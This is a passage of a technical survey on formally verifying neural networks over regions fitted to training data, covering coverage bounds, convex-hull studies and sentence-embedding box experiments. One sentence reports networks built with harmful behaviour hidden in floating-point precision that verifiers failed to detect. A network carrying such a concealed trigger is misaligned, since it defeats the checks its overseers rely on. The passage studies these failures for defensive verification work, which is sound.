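| Regions proved | 0% | 88.67% | 0% | 97.86% |
| Reworded questions inside | 50.91% | 1.95% | 37.13% | 0.09% |

The cubes have sides of 0.01. For the medical questions, they contain 10 of 11,209 reworded versions. A user needs to know the probability that a new input falls in a proved region. That probability is 0% for the large box. Even for variants of the questions the cubes surround, it is at most 0.09% for the medical cubes and 1.95% for the others.

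Covering the data with more, smaller regions usually makes each proof easier but reduces coverage. *Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes* (2021) describes a similar trade-off for monitors, which compare a running network's neuron values with boxes fitted earlier. Smaller clusters leave less empty space in the boxes, but very small ones take more computation and overfit. In the paper's example of five points in the plane, one box around all the points has area 0.72, while two boxes around clusters of three and two points have a total area of 0.09.

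There may be no size of region that both avoids the middle of the data and covers most new inputs. If the data are standard Gaussian with 30 coordinates, there are no clusters to find. The nearest of 1,904 training points is typically about 4.9 away from a new point, and the mean is only about 5.4 away. Balls around the training points would need a radius of about 4.9 to contain half of all new points, and more than a fifth of those balls would contain the mean. Balls small enough to avoid the middle of the data would therefore miss most new points. Casadio and colleagues also tried between 50 and 250 clusters, and ERAN verified at most about 4% of the boxes.

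A user who tries several values of k should compare them on inputs that weren't used to fit the regions, then estimate the coverage of the chosen union on another set of inputs. Reusing the comparison inputs makes the estimate too high, because k was chosen partly for happening to suit them. Suppose ten settings all have a true coverage of 60% and we test each on 100 inputs. The standard error is about 5 percentage points, so if the errors are independent, the highest of the ten estimates will average about 67%. Testing all ten on the same inputs reduces this bias by making their errors similar, but doesn't remove it.

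Kezins and colleagues chose HDBSCAN's minimum cluster size by how well the boxes separated 100 harmful prompts from 100 harmless ones, all held out from fitting. Because they chose the setting that scored best on these prompts, its score on them is likely too high. They then refitted the boxes to all 10,000 harmful prompts before verification, which left no harmful prompts for testing the final boxes. DeepSafe has no held-out data either, because it clusters the test set together with the training set.

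## What a proof over a fitted region establishes

When a verifier succeeds on a fitted region R, the result is the theorem

for every x in R, f(x) satisfies P.

A theorem proved over a fitted region R holds for every input in R, whether it comes from the process that produced the training data, from another process, or from someone trying to break the network. The training data only determined the choice of R, and the theorem itself makes no reference to data or probability. If half the training points had the wrong label, the theorem would still be true, though probably much less useful.

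If the region R is at a hidden layer or in an embedding space, the theorem is about g, the rest of the network, and applies to an input x only if h(x) lies in R. If R is a union of regions, the theorem covers only the pieces on which the verifier proved the property. These pieces are the *proved part* of R.

### From the theorem to real inputs

Let X be a new real input, drawn at random from some distribution. If X lies in the proved part, f(X) certainly satisfies P, so a violation can happen only outside it. Therefore

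Pr(f(X) violates P) ≤ Pr(X is outside the proved part).

The exact probability of a violation is the right-hand side multiplied by the network's failure rate on inputs outside the proved part. The proof gives no information about that rate, so the inequality uses the worst case, 100%. If the proved part misses 40% of real inputs and the network fails on 2% of those, the probability of a violation is 0.8%, but the proof shows only that it is at most 40%.

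The miss rate usually has to be measured, because the coverage bounds derived earlier apply to the whole fitted region, not to whatever part of it the verifier managed to prove. Measuring it takes m new real inputs that played no role in fitting the region or choosing its pieces. If the true miss rate is q, all m of them fall inside with probability (1 − q)^m. Values of q that make this probability smaller than 5% can be ruled out with 95% confidence, which leaves

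q ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/m).

If 1,000 inputs all fall inside the region, the upper limit on the share of real inputs outside it is 0.299%, with 95% confidence. Together with the proof, this shows at the same confidence that the network violates the property on less than 0.3% of real inputs. Lowering the limit to 0.01% would take about 30,000 inputs, all inside the region.

If some inputs fall outside, the limit is the largest q that gives at least a 5% chance of seeing that many misses or fewer. This is the one-sided *Clopper–Pearson* limit, which Walker and Lomuscio (2024) propose in *Tightening the Evaluation of PAC Bounds Using Formal Verification Results* for estimating the probability of a verified region. With 1,000 inputs, the limit is 0.47% for one miss, 1.7% for ten and about 43% for 400.

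### The same bound from plain testing

A simpler way to get a bound like this, with no region or verifier, is to run the network on the same 1,000 inputs and check whether each output satisfies P. If they all do, then by the same formula, violations have probability below 0.3%, with 95% confidence.

Plain testing never gives a worse upper limit on the violation rate than the proof does. Every test input in the proved part satisfies P, so the number of violations can't exceed the number of inputs outside it. If ten of the 1,000 test inputs fall outside and the network fails on one of them, testing gives a limit of 0.47% and the proof gives 1.7%.

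Walker and Lomuscio argue that combining a proof with testing can tighten the statistical bound on a network's error rate. In their example, a network makes 5% errors on 100 test inputs. Hoeffding's inequality adds 12.2 percentage points to the observed rate, giving an upper bound of about 17% on the true error rate. They calculate that a verified region containing 21% of the probability halves the added margin, which lowers the bound to about 11%. But the Clopper–Pearson upper limit for the same test results is 10.2% without any verified region.

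Their argument also has a gap. The number of errors among independent test inputs depends only on the overall error rate, so knowing that every error lies outside a region doesn't make the count more informative. It only shows that the error rate can't exceed the probability that an input falls outside the region. Suppose that probability is one half, the network errs on every input outside the region, and we run 10,000 tests. For a stated failure probability of 10⁻¹⁰, their closed-form bound actually fails with probability about 10⁻⁸.

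### What the proof adds

A statistical bound from testing applies only to the distribution that the test inputs came from. A network that fails on 0.1% of inputs has a 37% chance of passing 1,000 independent tests. An attacker who finds one of the failing inputs can submit it repeatedly, so the bound doesn't limit how often the network fails under attack. A proof that the network never fails within a region prevents this attack if the region contains every input the attacker can produce.

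The theorem also holds when the input distribution changes for less hostile reasons, such as users writing in a different style or a camera aging. The chance of a violation is still at most the new probability that an input falls outside the proved part. That probability may have grown, and the proof doesn't limit by how much. An attacker would obviously look for inputs outside R.

Testing also can't guarantee the network's behaviour on any particular future input. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (2023) notes that tests guided by a model of the data distribution find more meaningful faults but can't give a deterministic guarantee. After a proof, the system can check whether each input x lies in the part of the region where P is proved. If it does, f(x) is certain to satisfy P. If it doesn't, the system can raise a warning or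 use a fallback, as Cheng and colleagues suggest for the Audi network.

This advantage is smaller for properties that a program can check from the output alone. If a steering command must stay below some limit, a program can check the command on every input, including those outside R. A filter for harmful messages could add the rule "flag everything in R", which makes the property true on R without any proof. If a verifier proves that the network already flags everything in R, users know before deployment that the rule would never change the network's answer, and they can leave it out.

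### When the verifier finds a counterexample

A counterexample refutes the theorem but, as with the textureless road images, gives no estimate of how often the network fails on real inputs.

Toledo, Shriver and colleagues, in *Distribution Models for Falsification and Verification of DNNs*, write that verification tools which ignore the input distribution waste effort on irrelevant inputs and report false violations. These violations do disprove the claim given to the verifier, but not the claim about real inputs that the user had in mind. Their method adds a model of the data distribution to the problem, so that the tools search only realistic inputs. In their tests with seven tools, two networks and 93 distribution models, the counterexamples were much more representative of the data, although performance varied with the domain, the model and the tool. The tools would miss failures on real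 inputs that the distribution model can't represent.

A counterexample can also matter when no input corresponds to it exactly. As with the unwanted points next to a shrunken box, the network violates the property at every vector within a certain distance of the counterexample, and that distance depends on the score margin. If any real sentence has an embedding within that distance, the failure is real.

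Users often respond to an off-distribution counterexample by reshaping R, for example by moving one side of a box until the point is outside. If the verifier then succeeds, it has proved a weaker claim about the same network, and the proof doesn't cover real inputs in the part the user cut off. If that part held 3% of real inputs, the bound on the probability of a violation rises by 3 percentage points.

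Cutting a fitted region down far enough will almost always produce a proof. If a network classifies a point correctly and no other class ties with the right one, the property holds on some small ball around that point because the scores change continuously. A proof over a fitted region therefore means little unless the report also gives the region's coverage.

Retraining the network is different because R and the claim stay the same, so a successful new proof answers the original question. If R is at a hidden layer, this works only if the earlier layers stay fixed. Otherwise the data points map to different vectors and R has to be fitted again.

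### What does not follow

**Anything outside R.** The network may fail at a point immediately outside the boundary, and the proof would still be correct.

A proof over a fitted region R doesn't establish that R matches the intended class. R is fitted to examples of that class, but it can also contain other inputs. Casadio and colleagues start from the question "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?", which asks whether the chatbot is human. The language model Vicuna rephrased it as "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which doesn't. If the embedding of the rephrased question lies in R, the proof guarantees that the network will misclassify it. Casadio and colleagues call such cases *embedding errors*. These errors are hard to find by inspecting R, because there is no way to turn its points back into sentences.

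A proof that the network gives one answer throughout a fitted region R does not establish that the answer is correct between the data points. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) distinguishes two ways a classifier can fail when someone alters an input. Its answer can change although the true label stays the same, or its answer can stay the same although the true label changes. The proof rules out the first failure within R but not the second, which becomes more likely as R grows because a larger region can include more inputs with a different true label.

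A filter that calls every message harmful satisfies the property "flags everything in R" for every R. The proof is therefore informative only alongside the filter's false alarm rate on harmless messages.

If the verifier analysed only the classifier g, the theorem applies to a message x only when its embedding h(x) is in the fitted region R. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the embedding model will put x there. A misspelling could move a harmful message's vector out of R, to a place where the classifier labels it harmless. The theorem would still be true, but it wouldn't apply to that message.

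A proof over a fitted region does not establish that the deployed program computes f exactly. Verifiers bound the network's output in exact arithmetic, but deployed networks use floating-point numbers. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built networks whose harmful behaviour depends on the precision or order of the calculations, and none of the verifiers they tested detected it.

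### Confidence ellipsoids

A user can also get the coverage by assuming something about the input distribution instead of counting fresh inputs, as with the covariance ellipsoids described earlier. Fazlyab and colleagues choose an ellipsoid that contains a random input X with probability at least p, then prove that the network satisfies the property on the whole ellipsoid. By the inequality derived above, f(X) satisfies the property with probability at least p. The size of the ellipsoid comes from the Gaussian rule or the more cautious rule, and both need the true mean and covariance.

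In the four-point example, the points (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) have mean zero and variance 1/2 in each coordinate, and the network computes |x₁| + |x₂|. The largest output on a disc of radius ρ around the origin is √2 × ρ, so the property that the output is at most 3 holds on the disc of radius 3/√2 ≈ 2.12. The squared Mahalanobis distance at the edge of this disc is (3/√2)² / (1/2) = 9. The conclusions we can draw from this proof depend on what we know about the inputs.

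| What we know about the inputs | Probability that the output is at most 3 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | no guarantee |
| Mean and covariance | at least 1 − 2/9 = 77.8% |
| Mean and covariance, and that they are Gaussian | at least 1 − e^(−9/2) = 98.9% |
| 1,000 fresh inputs all fell in the disc | at least 99.7%, with 95% confidence |

The second row is low because it allows for strange distributions. The worst has 7/9 of its probability at the centre and the other 2/9 just outside the disc. For 30 coordinates and p = 0.95, the corresponding distribution has 95% of its probability at the mean and 5% at a Mahalanobis distance of about 24.5. Real data rarely look like this, but knowing only the mean and covariance matrix isn't enough to rule it out.

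Fazlyab and colleagues also use the method in the other direction, starting with a 95% ellipsoid for the input and using semidefinite programming to search for a small ellipsoid that contains all the corresponding outputs. This second ellipsoid contains the network's output with probability at least 95%. Their only experiment used randomly weighted networks with two inputs, two outputs and one hidden layer of 10, 30 or 50 neurons, and didn't test the method on real data.

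### Worst-case CVaR

A bound on the probability of a violation doesn't measure how large the violation is. If the output limit is 3 and two networks each exceed it on 5% of inputs, one by 0.01 and the other by 100, both have the same probability of violation.

The *conditional value-at-risk* (CVaR) at level ε is the average loss over the worst fraction ε of cases. Let the loss be the output minus 3, and suppose that both networks have a loss of −1 on the other 95% of inputs. With ε = 0.2, the worst fifth consists of the 5% that exceed the limit and another 15% with a loss of −1. The average is about −0.75 for the first network and 24.25 for the second, so only the first meets a requirement that the CVaR be at most 0. Meeting this requirement also ensures that the probability of a violation is at most ε.

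Kishida (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Safety Verification of Neural Networks via Worst-Case CVaR*, extends the semidefinite method of Fazlyab and colleagues by requiring the guarantee to hold for every distribution with a given mean and covariance.

1. Choose a quadratic function of the input whose worst-case CVaR over all these distributions is at most 0. A small semidefinite program can check this.
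2. Describe the ReLU neurons by quadratic constraints, as before.
3. Search for multipliers which prove that the output loss never exceeds the input function, at any x.

Raising a loss at every point can't lower its CVaR, so the output's CVaR is also at most 0. Unlike a proof over a fitted region, the third step compares two functions over the whole input space. Only the first step uses the distribution.

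Kishida proves that if the input set has to be an ellipsoid shaped by the covariance matrix, the CVaR method at level ε produces the same ellipsoid as the method of Fazlyab and colleagues with p = 1 − ε. At ε = 2/9, it would return the disc of radius 2.12 in the four-point example. Unlike the older method, the CVaR method also works with other input shapes, such as polytopes.

Kishida tested it on a classifier of 8 × 8 images of handwritten digits, with one hidden layer of 32 neurons and 98% test accuracy. The inputs were random samples from six kinds of distribution, all meant to have the same mean and covariance as the images of a 6. For each sample, Kishida measured the margin between the score for 6 and the highest score for any other digit. The table gives three of the six results, with ε = 0.2.

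| Distribution | Samples classified as 6 | Average margin in the worst fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 100% | 6.45 |
| Normal | 100% | 4.28 |
| Student's t | 94.3% | −0.09 |

Student's t-distribution produces extreme values much more often than the normal distribution, and the worst fifth of its samples has a slightly negative average margin. This doesn't strictly contradict the guarantee, because the guarantee covers each rival digit separately and the measured margin uses whichever rival scores highest. The samples match real handwritten sixes only in mean and covariance, so the experiment measures how the classifier handles the distributions that the method allows for, most of which are unlike real images.

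The CVaR method also needs the true mean and covariance. Kishida advises considering the size of the data set and the uncertainty in these two quantities when choosing ε, then checking the CVaR on held-out data. This check requires the held-out sample that the distributional assumption was supposed to replace.

### When the whole distribution is known

If the user can supply the full input distribution, a verifier can compute lower and upper bounds on the probability that the network behaves safely. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) divides the input space and searches for pieces on which the network is entirely safe or entirely unsafe. The total probability of the safe pieces is the lower bound, and 1 minus the total probability of the unsafe pieces is the upper bound. To find these pieces, the method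 samples inputs near the boundary between safe and unsafe behaviour and fits regression trees to them. It then refines the division, using probability to decide which pieces to work on first.

This suits a known disturbance, such as sensor noise with a measured distribution. Nobody has an exact distribution for photographs or sentences, so a learned model has to take its place. Abu Zaid and colleagues designed one such model, a flow in which the region with 95% of the probability corresponds to a simple flat-sided shape that verifiers can handle. But the 95% is a probability under the flow, so a user still has to count how many real inputs the region contains.

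## Measurements: do test images fall inside the convex hull of the training images?

Almost no test images lie inside the convex hull of the training images once the images have more than a few dozen coordinates. Two studies established this in 2021 by checking standard image datasets. Their counts agree with the theory above, but the studies started a dispute about whether networks are less reliable on inputs outside the hull.

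### Counting test images inside the hull

Standard image collections contain training images, which the network learns from, and test images, which researchers hold back to measure its accuracy. Both sets usually come from the same source, so the share of test images inside the training hull estimates the hull's coverage.

The membership test is the linear program described earlier, with one weight per training point. Barbiero and colleagues print a version that omits the requirement that weights be non-negative. Without that requirement, the program only checks whether a point lies in the flat space that the data span, and with many more data points than coordinates, nearly every point does. They describe a convex combination in the text, so the omission is probably a misprint. Balestriero and colleagues don't state which method they used.

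Balestriero and colleagues first tested images in pixel space, using MNIST, CIFAR and ImageNet. They reduced each image to either a patch from its centre or a smoothed, shrunken copy, and varied the size of these reduced images up to 147 coordinates. As the number of coordinates grew, the share of test images inside the convex hull of the training images fell exponentially, and it became negligible long before the images reached full size.

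These counts also answer the question for full images, because adding coordinates cannot bring a point outside the hull into it. If a test image is a weighted average of training images, the same weights reproduce every patch of it, so an image with a patch outside the hull of the training patches is also outside the hull of the full training images.

They then tested embeddings with 512 coordinates. One set came from ResNet18, an image classifier trained on ImageNet, and another from a random projection, which multiplies the pixels by a matrix of random numbers. They selected 10, 20 or 30 of the coordinates at random. The table gives the share of test images inside the hull.

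| Embedding | Images | 10 coordinates | 20 coordinates | 30 coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained ResNet18 | MNIST | 95% | 52% | 14% |
| Trained ResNet18 | CIFAR | 92% | 21% | 0% |
| Trained ResNet18 | ImageNet | 90% | 26% | 1% |
| Random projection | MNIST | 83% | 12% | 0% |
| Random projection | CIFAR | 89% | 41% | 15% |
| Random projection | ImageNet | 81% | 48% | 22% |

For photographs at 20 and 30 coordinates, fewer test images fall inside the hull with the trained network's features than with random numbers. Learned features make the classes easier to separate, but they don't bring new photographs into the hull. Balestriero and colleagues attribute this to embedded images behaving more like Gaussian samples than pixels do. The MNIST figures for the trained network are uncertain (14% ± 12), so they depend heavily on which coordinates were selected.

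By the projection argument, the share of test images inside the hull can't be higher in all 512 coordinates than in 30 of them. A box fitted to the same data contains far more of the test images. With 50,000 training images and 512 coordinates, it misses on average at most 1,024/50,001 of them, or about 2%.

A verification domain would usually enclose the images of one class, because the property to prove is that the network gives that class's label. The hull of one class lies inside the hull of all classes, so these counts are upper bounds on the number of test images it contains.

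### One degree of freedom in many dimensions

Balestriero and colleagues also measured coverage on synthetic data, including the curve around a simplex described earlier, which has a single degree of freedom.

In the version with 31 straight edges in 30 dimensions, a new point is in the hull only if training points lie on both sides of it on the same edge, because an average that includes any point off the edge also lies off the edge. If a point is equally likely to lie on any edge, the hull of 31 random training points contains a new point about 10% of the time. On a straight line, which also has one degree of freedom, it would do so 94% of the time.

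Balestriero and colleagues also drew Gaussian data from a flat four-dimensional subspace and found that adding coordinates around it did not change how many training points the hull needed. The added coordinates are fixed linear functions of the original four, so any weights that reproduce the four reproduce the rest. This fits their conclusion that the required number of training points depends on the dimension of the flat space and grows exponentially with it.

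If the edges of the curve are straight, the number of training points needed grows in proportion to the number of edges, so the curve doesn't support the claim of exponential growth. At most two training points on each edge can be vertices of the hull, so the average miss rate with N training points is at most 62/(N + 1), and 6,199 points bring it down to 1%. The hull of training points on a circle never contains a new point from the circle, however many training points there are, even though the circle spans only two dimensions. Coverage therefore depends on how the data fill or bend through the flat space they span, as well as on the dimension of that space.

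### How far outside the hull

Yousefzadeh (2021), in *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets*, looked for a plane separating each MNIST and CIFAR-10 test image from all the training images. Every test image was outside the hull. The same was true when CIFAR-10 images were represented by the 64 features that a trained ResNet computes just before its final classification layer.

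He then measured how far outside they were. For each test image x, he found the non-negative weights, adding up to 1, that minimise

‖x − (λ₁p₁ + … + λ_N p_N)‖².

The result is the point of the hull closest to x. To save time, Yousefzadeh first solved this least-squares problem for part of the training set, then repeatedly added more images and continued from the previous solution until he had included them all. Because the problem is convex, he could check that the final answer was optimal. The closest point usually combines only a few training images, 26 in one of his examples.

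The table compares these distances for CIFAR-10, with pixel values from 0 to 255. The second row comes from his statement that the average distance is 10% of the hull's diameter, and the last row is simple arithmetic.

| | Distance |
|---|---|
| Closest pair of training images | 701 |
| Average test image to the hull | about 1,360 |
| Farthest test image to the hull | about 3,500 |
| Average pair of training images | 4,838 |
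| Diameter of the hull (farthest pair of training images) | 13,621 |
| All-black image to all-white image | 14,134 |

Yousefzadeh describes the test images as surrounding the hull "like a mist, not too far, and not too close", at distances from 1% to 27% of the diameter. (The figure of 3,500 is nearer 26%.) These percentages look small because the diameter is the distance between two very unusual training images, which are almost as far apart as a black image and a white one. The average test image lies outside the hull by 28% of the average distance between two training images, and the farthest by 72%.

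In several of the verification competition's image problems, the largest radius lets every pixel value change by up to 8 brightness levels. This moves an image with 3,072 pixel values a distance of at most 8 × √3,072, or about 443. If the hull were enlarged by that much in every direction, the average test image would still be well outside it.

He also found that test images with shuffled pixels were outside the hull of shuffled training images, at distances "orders of magnitude larger" than those for real images, and that uniformly random images were further out still. He gives no figures, and differences that large are geometrically impossible. The average of 50,000 random images lies in their hull and is almost exactly mid-grey, and a random image is about 4,080 from mid-grey. A random image is therefore at most about 4,080 from the hull, which is about three times the distance for real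 test images.

Yousefzadeh cites his earlier work with Furong Huang, which used distances to the convex hulls of the ten digit classes to predict the labels of MNIST test images. With 100 coordinates, the predictions were correct for more than 98.5% of the images.

### Are networks less accurate outside the hull?

When every test image falls outside the hull, membership counts can't show whether being outside affects accuracy, because there are no test images inside to compare with. Image classifiers still get most test images right, so high accuracy is possible outside the hull.

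Barbiero and colleagues made the comparison in 2020 on 109 classification data sets with between 2 and 3,758 features, many of which had test points both inside and outside the hull. They trained three standard classifiers, none of them a neural network, and computed the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of a class's members that the classifier finds with the share of its predictions of that class that are correct.

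| Classifier | Training data | Test points inside the hull | Test points outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| Support vector machine | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| Random forest | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.82 |

All three did worse outside the hull, by 0.04 to 0.09. The hull's boundary may not cause the drop, since points outside also tend to be further from the training data. The two averages may also cover different data sets, because a data set with no test points inside the hull has no inside score. Barbiero and colleagues warn that a point just outside the hull but near known points may be easier than one inside it in a sparse area.

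Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, tested this for neural networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10. He compressed the 128 values of the last hidden layer to 16 coordinates, where about half of the test images were inside the hull of the training images. He then used hull membership and distance to the nearest training image to predict whether the network would classify a test image correctly. Distance was the main predictor, and the effect of membership was unreliable across networks and data sets. An image just outside the hull but close to a training image was more likely to be classified correctly than one inside the hull but far from any training image.

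A fitted hull is a poor guide to where a network works well. The network is more likely to fail in parts of the hull that contain few training images, which may be why a verifier finds counterexamples there.

A model's behavior inside the hull does not determine its behavior outside it. In *Over-parameterization*, a short work in progress, Yousefzadeh (2022) states that a polynomial of high enough degree can be changed in infinitely many ways outside the hull while staying almost the same inside. In his 2021 experiments, small ReLU networks trained with different procedures separated the training points perfectly but gave different outputs outside the hull.

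### Is everything outside the hull extrapolation?

Balestriero and colleagues define *interpolation* as prediction inside the convex hull of the training data and *extrapolation* as prediction outside it. By this definition, nearly all learning from high-dimensional data is extrapolation, which conflicts with the common view that neural networks interpolate well and extrapolate badly. An earlier paper, *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)*, states that generalising in high dimensions requires leaving the hull, even when new data come from the same distribution, and credits a 2009 textbook for the idea.

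Bonnasse-Gahot accepts the counts but disputes the conclusion. He compressed the hidden layer with an autoencoder and passed the reconstructed values to the rest of the network. Four to eight coordinates were enough to keep the network's accuracy, and with eight or fewer, nearly all the test images were inside the hull. To show how both counts can be true, he gives the example of two neurons that respond to a single variable. Any value between two training values is inside their hull, which is an interval. But the neurons' responses trace a curve as the variable changes, so their response to that value is off the straight line between the two training responses.

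Balestriero and colleagues had anticipated this kind of reply. They took the corners of an eight-dimensional cube, each of which is outside the hull of the others, and compressed them to two dimensions with eight popular methods. In every resulting picture, at least one corner was inside the hull of the others, because a nonlinear compression can put a point inside a hull when it was originally outside. Bonnasse-Gahot's networks kept their accuracy, which is evidence that his compression retained what the classifier needs, but it doesn't show that the original vectors were inside any convex region.

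A verifier could use the compressed hull by placing the autoencoder's decoder in front of the remaining layers, as with the flow described earlier. The proof would then cover only the reconstructed vectors, so the user would have to add a margin for the reconstruction error to cover the real ones.

Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, thinks both sides are probably right. Following François Chollet, he suggests that most predictions are for inputs outside the hull but are close to interpolation along the curved, low-dimensional surface on which natural data lie. He expects networks to do badly beyond that surface.

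The choice of coordinates also matters. *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (2026) trained a network to compute sin x for x between −π and π. The network had a large error outside that range, but an identical network given the pair (sin x, cos x) as input had an error below 1% there. The paper calls the second case interpolation, because every x maps to a point on the same circle. By the hull definition it is still extrapolation, because a new point on a circle lies outside the convex hull of the training points on that circle.

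Some researchers still use the hull to mark where a model can be trusted. *Uncertainty in the era of machine learning for atomistic modeling* (2025) presents it as a test for in-distribution data but warns that most points fail it in high dimensions. Others have loosened the hull. *An Extended Validity Domain for Constraint Learning* (2024) cites Balestriero and colleagues to argue that the hull may be too conservative, and *Improved uncertainty quantification for neural networks with Bayesian last layer* (2023) allows negative weights in the combinations that define the hull and measures how large the weights must be to reach a given point.

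*Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025) hypothesizes that each internal vector of DINOv2, a vision model, is a sum of points from several convex hulls, perhaps one for the kind of object and another for its position. If the training data contain only a rabbit on the left and a car on the right, a single hull contains only mixtures of those two vectors, while a sum of hulls also contains the vector for a rabbit on the right, which is a realistic input.

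Other recent work directly measures or bounds errors away from the training data. *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (2026) took a network trained on handwritten digits and tested it on printed ones. Accuracy was relatively high for seven of the ten digits but poor for 6, 7 and 9. It was higher where the network's outputs depended on its weights in much the same way for printed digits as for the training images. *Into the danger zone* (2026) examines which assumptions about the function being learned make prediction far outside the training domain stable. The safe distance can grow with the number of dimensions if the function is increasingly smooth in the later coordinates, but a user can rarely check this for photographs or sentences.

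## Verification experiments on sentence embeddings

The image studies counted how many new inputs fall inside a fitted hull but did not try to prove anything about a network on that hull. Casadio and colleagues did both, using boxes around sentence embeddings. In 2022 they proved almost nothing, but in a follow-up they proved the property on many smaller boxes, which may contain few new sentences.

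### Boxes around "are you a robot?"

Some laws forbid chatbots from misleading people about being machines, so a chatbot has to recognise when a user asks whether it is one, however the user phrases the question. The R-U-A-Robot data set contains positive sentences, which ask this ("are you a chatbot"), negative sentences, which do not ("is that the same thing as a robot?"), and ambiguous sentences, which might ("are you a man or a woman?"). Casadio and colleagues converted the sentences into 384-dimensional vectors with the embedding model Sentence-BERT and fitted regions to the 1,904 positive training sentences. They wanted a region that contains positive sentences and no negative ones, so that a verifier could prove that a classifier flags every point in it.

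The first input domain tried was a convex hull. Computing its facets would have taken far too long, and an approximate algorithm produced a hull that contained almost none of the points. Even an exact hull would probably have missed nearly every new sentence, as in the Gaussian examples.

That left boxes. The table gives the share of each kind of sentence inside them.

| Region | Training positives | Test positives | Test negatives | Test ambiguous |
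|---|---|---|---|---|
| One box | 100% | 74.26% | 7.25% | 28.43% |
| One rotated box | 100% | 54.90% | 0.78% | 1.96% |
| One shrunk box | 8.19% | 5.15% | 0% | 1.96% |
| One shrunk rotated box | 79.69% | 39.46% | 0% | 1.96% |
| 29 boxes, one per cluster | 100% | 15.20% | 0% | 0.98% |
| 4 rotated boxes, one per cluster | 100% | 36.52% | 0% | 0.98% |

These percentages are consistent with a test set of 408 positive, 510 negative and 102 ambiguous sentences. The plain box contains 303 of the positives and 37 of the negatives, while the rotated box contains 224 of the positives and 4 of the negatives.

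The last four regions contain no negative training sentences and none of the 510 negative test sentences. If the test sentences are independent draws, then with 95% confidence, fewer than 0.6% of new negatives fall in any one of these regions. But even the best of them, the shrunk rotated box, contains only 39% of the positive test sentences, compared with about twice that share of the positive training sentences.

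### Comparing the boxes with the 40% limit

By the leave-one-out argument, a box around 1,904 points with 384 coordinates misses at most 40% of new points on average. The plain box missed 25.7% of the positive test sentences. This is also lower than the 33% expected for independent coordinates, presumably because the coordinates of an embedding are correlated.

The rotated box missed 45.1% of the test sentences. The limit does not cover this box, because the training sentences determined its rotation as well as its bounds. With only 408 test sentences, the measured rate could be off by about 5 percentage points either way, so the true miss rate might be 40%. The result is weak evidence that learning the rotation from the data did harm, though it agrees with the Gaussian example.

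A difference between the training and test sentences could also raise the miss rates. Casadio and colleagues infer a slight shift between the two sets from the accuracy of a linear classifier. It classified over 97% of sentences in every class correctly when fitted to all the data, and around 93% of the test set when fitted only to the training sentences. That drop might be ordinary overfitting, since a linear classifier on 384 coordinates has many parameters.

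Pooling the sentences, splitting them at random and refitting the boxes would settle the question. A random split removes any shift between the training and test data. The 40% limit for the plain box then holds, even though grammar templates generated many of the sentences, because each sentence is equally likely to end up in the test set.

### No proofs in 384 dimensions

The classifiers had three layers, with 256, 128 and 2 neurons. For training, Casadio and colleagues merged the ambiguous sentences with the positive ones, reasoning that a chatbot should identify itself when in doubt. The classifiers correctly labelled about 95–96% of the test set and every positive sentence inside the fitted boxes.

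The experiments covered 35 combinations of embedding model, network depth, training method and number of boxes (up to 500). The verifier ERAN did not prove the property for any box.

A linear classifier separates the classes almost perfectly. If a linear classifier labels every positive sentence correctly, it also labels every point in the convex hull of their embeddings correctly, but it may mislabel the corners of a box, which combine extreme values from different sentences.

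These extremes add up over 384 coordinates. The volume that the study reports for its fitted boxes corresponds to an average width of about 0.15 per coordinate. Across such a box, a linear score with slope 1 that weights all coordinates equally varies by about 2.9. The same score varies by about 0.04 across the largest cubes that ERAN could verify around single sentences, which had a radius of 0.001. These cubes were too small to contain a second sentence, since the closest sentences in the data set were about 0.05 apart.

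ERAN's failure to verify the boxes doesn't show that the network misclassifies anything in them. The property almost certainly fails on the shrunk boxes, though, because each has a side immediately next to a negative sentence. It is unknown whether the clustered boxes contain counterexamples. Casadio and colleagues suspected that verification failed because of the boxes' volume, how densely the sentences are packed, and ERAN's imprecision in so many dimensions.

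They then used principal component analysis to reduce the embeddings from 384 to 30 coordinates. ERAN now proved the property on two boxes, one holding 6 positive sentences and the other 3, but only for robustly trained networks. The sentences in each box differ by a character or two. The 3 sentences in the second box are "who am i chatting with?", the same question without its question mark, and the same question with "with" misspelled as "iwth".

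### Smaller boxes and a second data set

*ANTONIO* (2023) describes a software library that grew out of this work. The library combines dimension reduction, clustering and rotation with boxes around reworded sentences, and retrains the network on the result. The argument for combining these steps is that none is enough alone.

Casadio and colleagues used the library in their follow-up, with 30 coordinates throughout. They kept the robot questions and added 989 medical questions from Reddit, which a chatbot might need to recognise to avoid giving medical advice. The baseline classifier, with layers of 128 and 2 neurons, correctly classified 93.57% of the robot test set and 94.49% of the medical test set.

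The follow-up also introduced a measure called *generalisability*, the share of altered positive sentences that fall inside at least one box. A program altered the sentences with edits such as inserting, deleting or swapping characters, dropping or repeating words, and changing tenses. For the medical questions, the study also used Polyjuice, a language model that rewrites sentences. This report uses the term *containment* instead, because the measure is narrower than coverage of new questions.

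The table gives the results for the baseline classifier and ERAN. All boxes are rotated. The width is the side length of a cube with the same volume as the average box.

| Region | Width, robot data | Robot: boxes proved | Robot: variants inside | Medical: boxes proved | Medical: variants inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One shrunk box | 0.46 | 0% | 50.91% | 0% | 37.13% |
| 50 clusters | 0.29 | 0% | not reported | 0% | not reported |
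| 100 clusters | 0.27 | 1.33% | not reported | 0% | not reported |
| 200 clusters | 0.22 | 0.52% | not reported | 2.10% | not reported |
| 250 clusters | 0.20 | 0.41% | not reported | 4.08% | not reported |
| Cubes of radius 0.05 | 0.10 | 0% | 38.47% | 5.00% | 28.49% |
| Boxes around a question's own variants | 0.10 | 1.80% | 47.67% | 50.09% | 28.74% |
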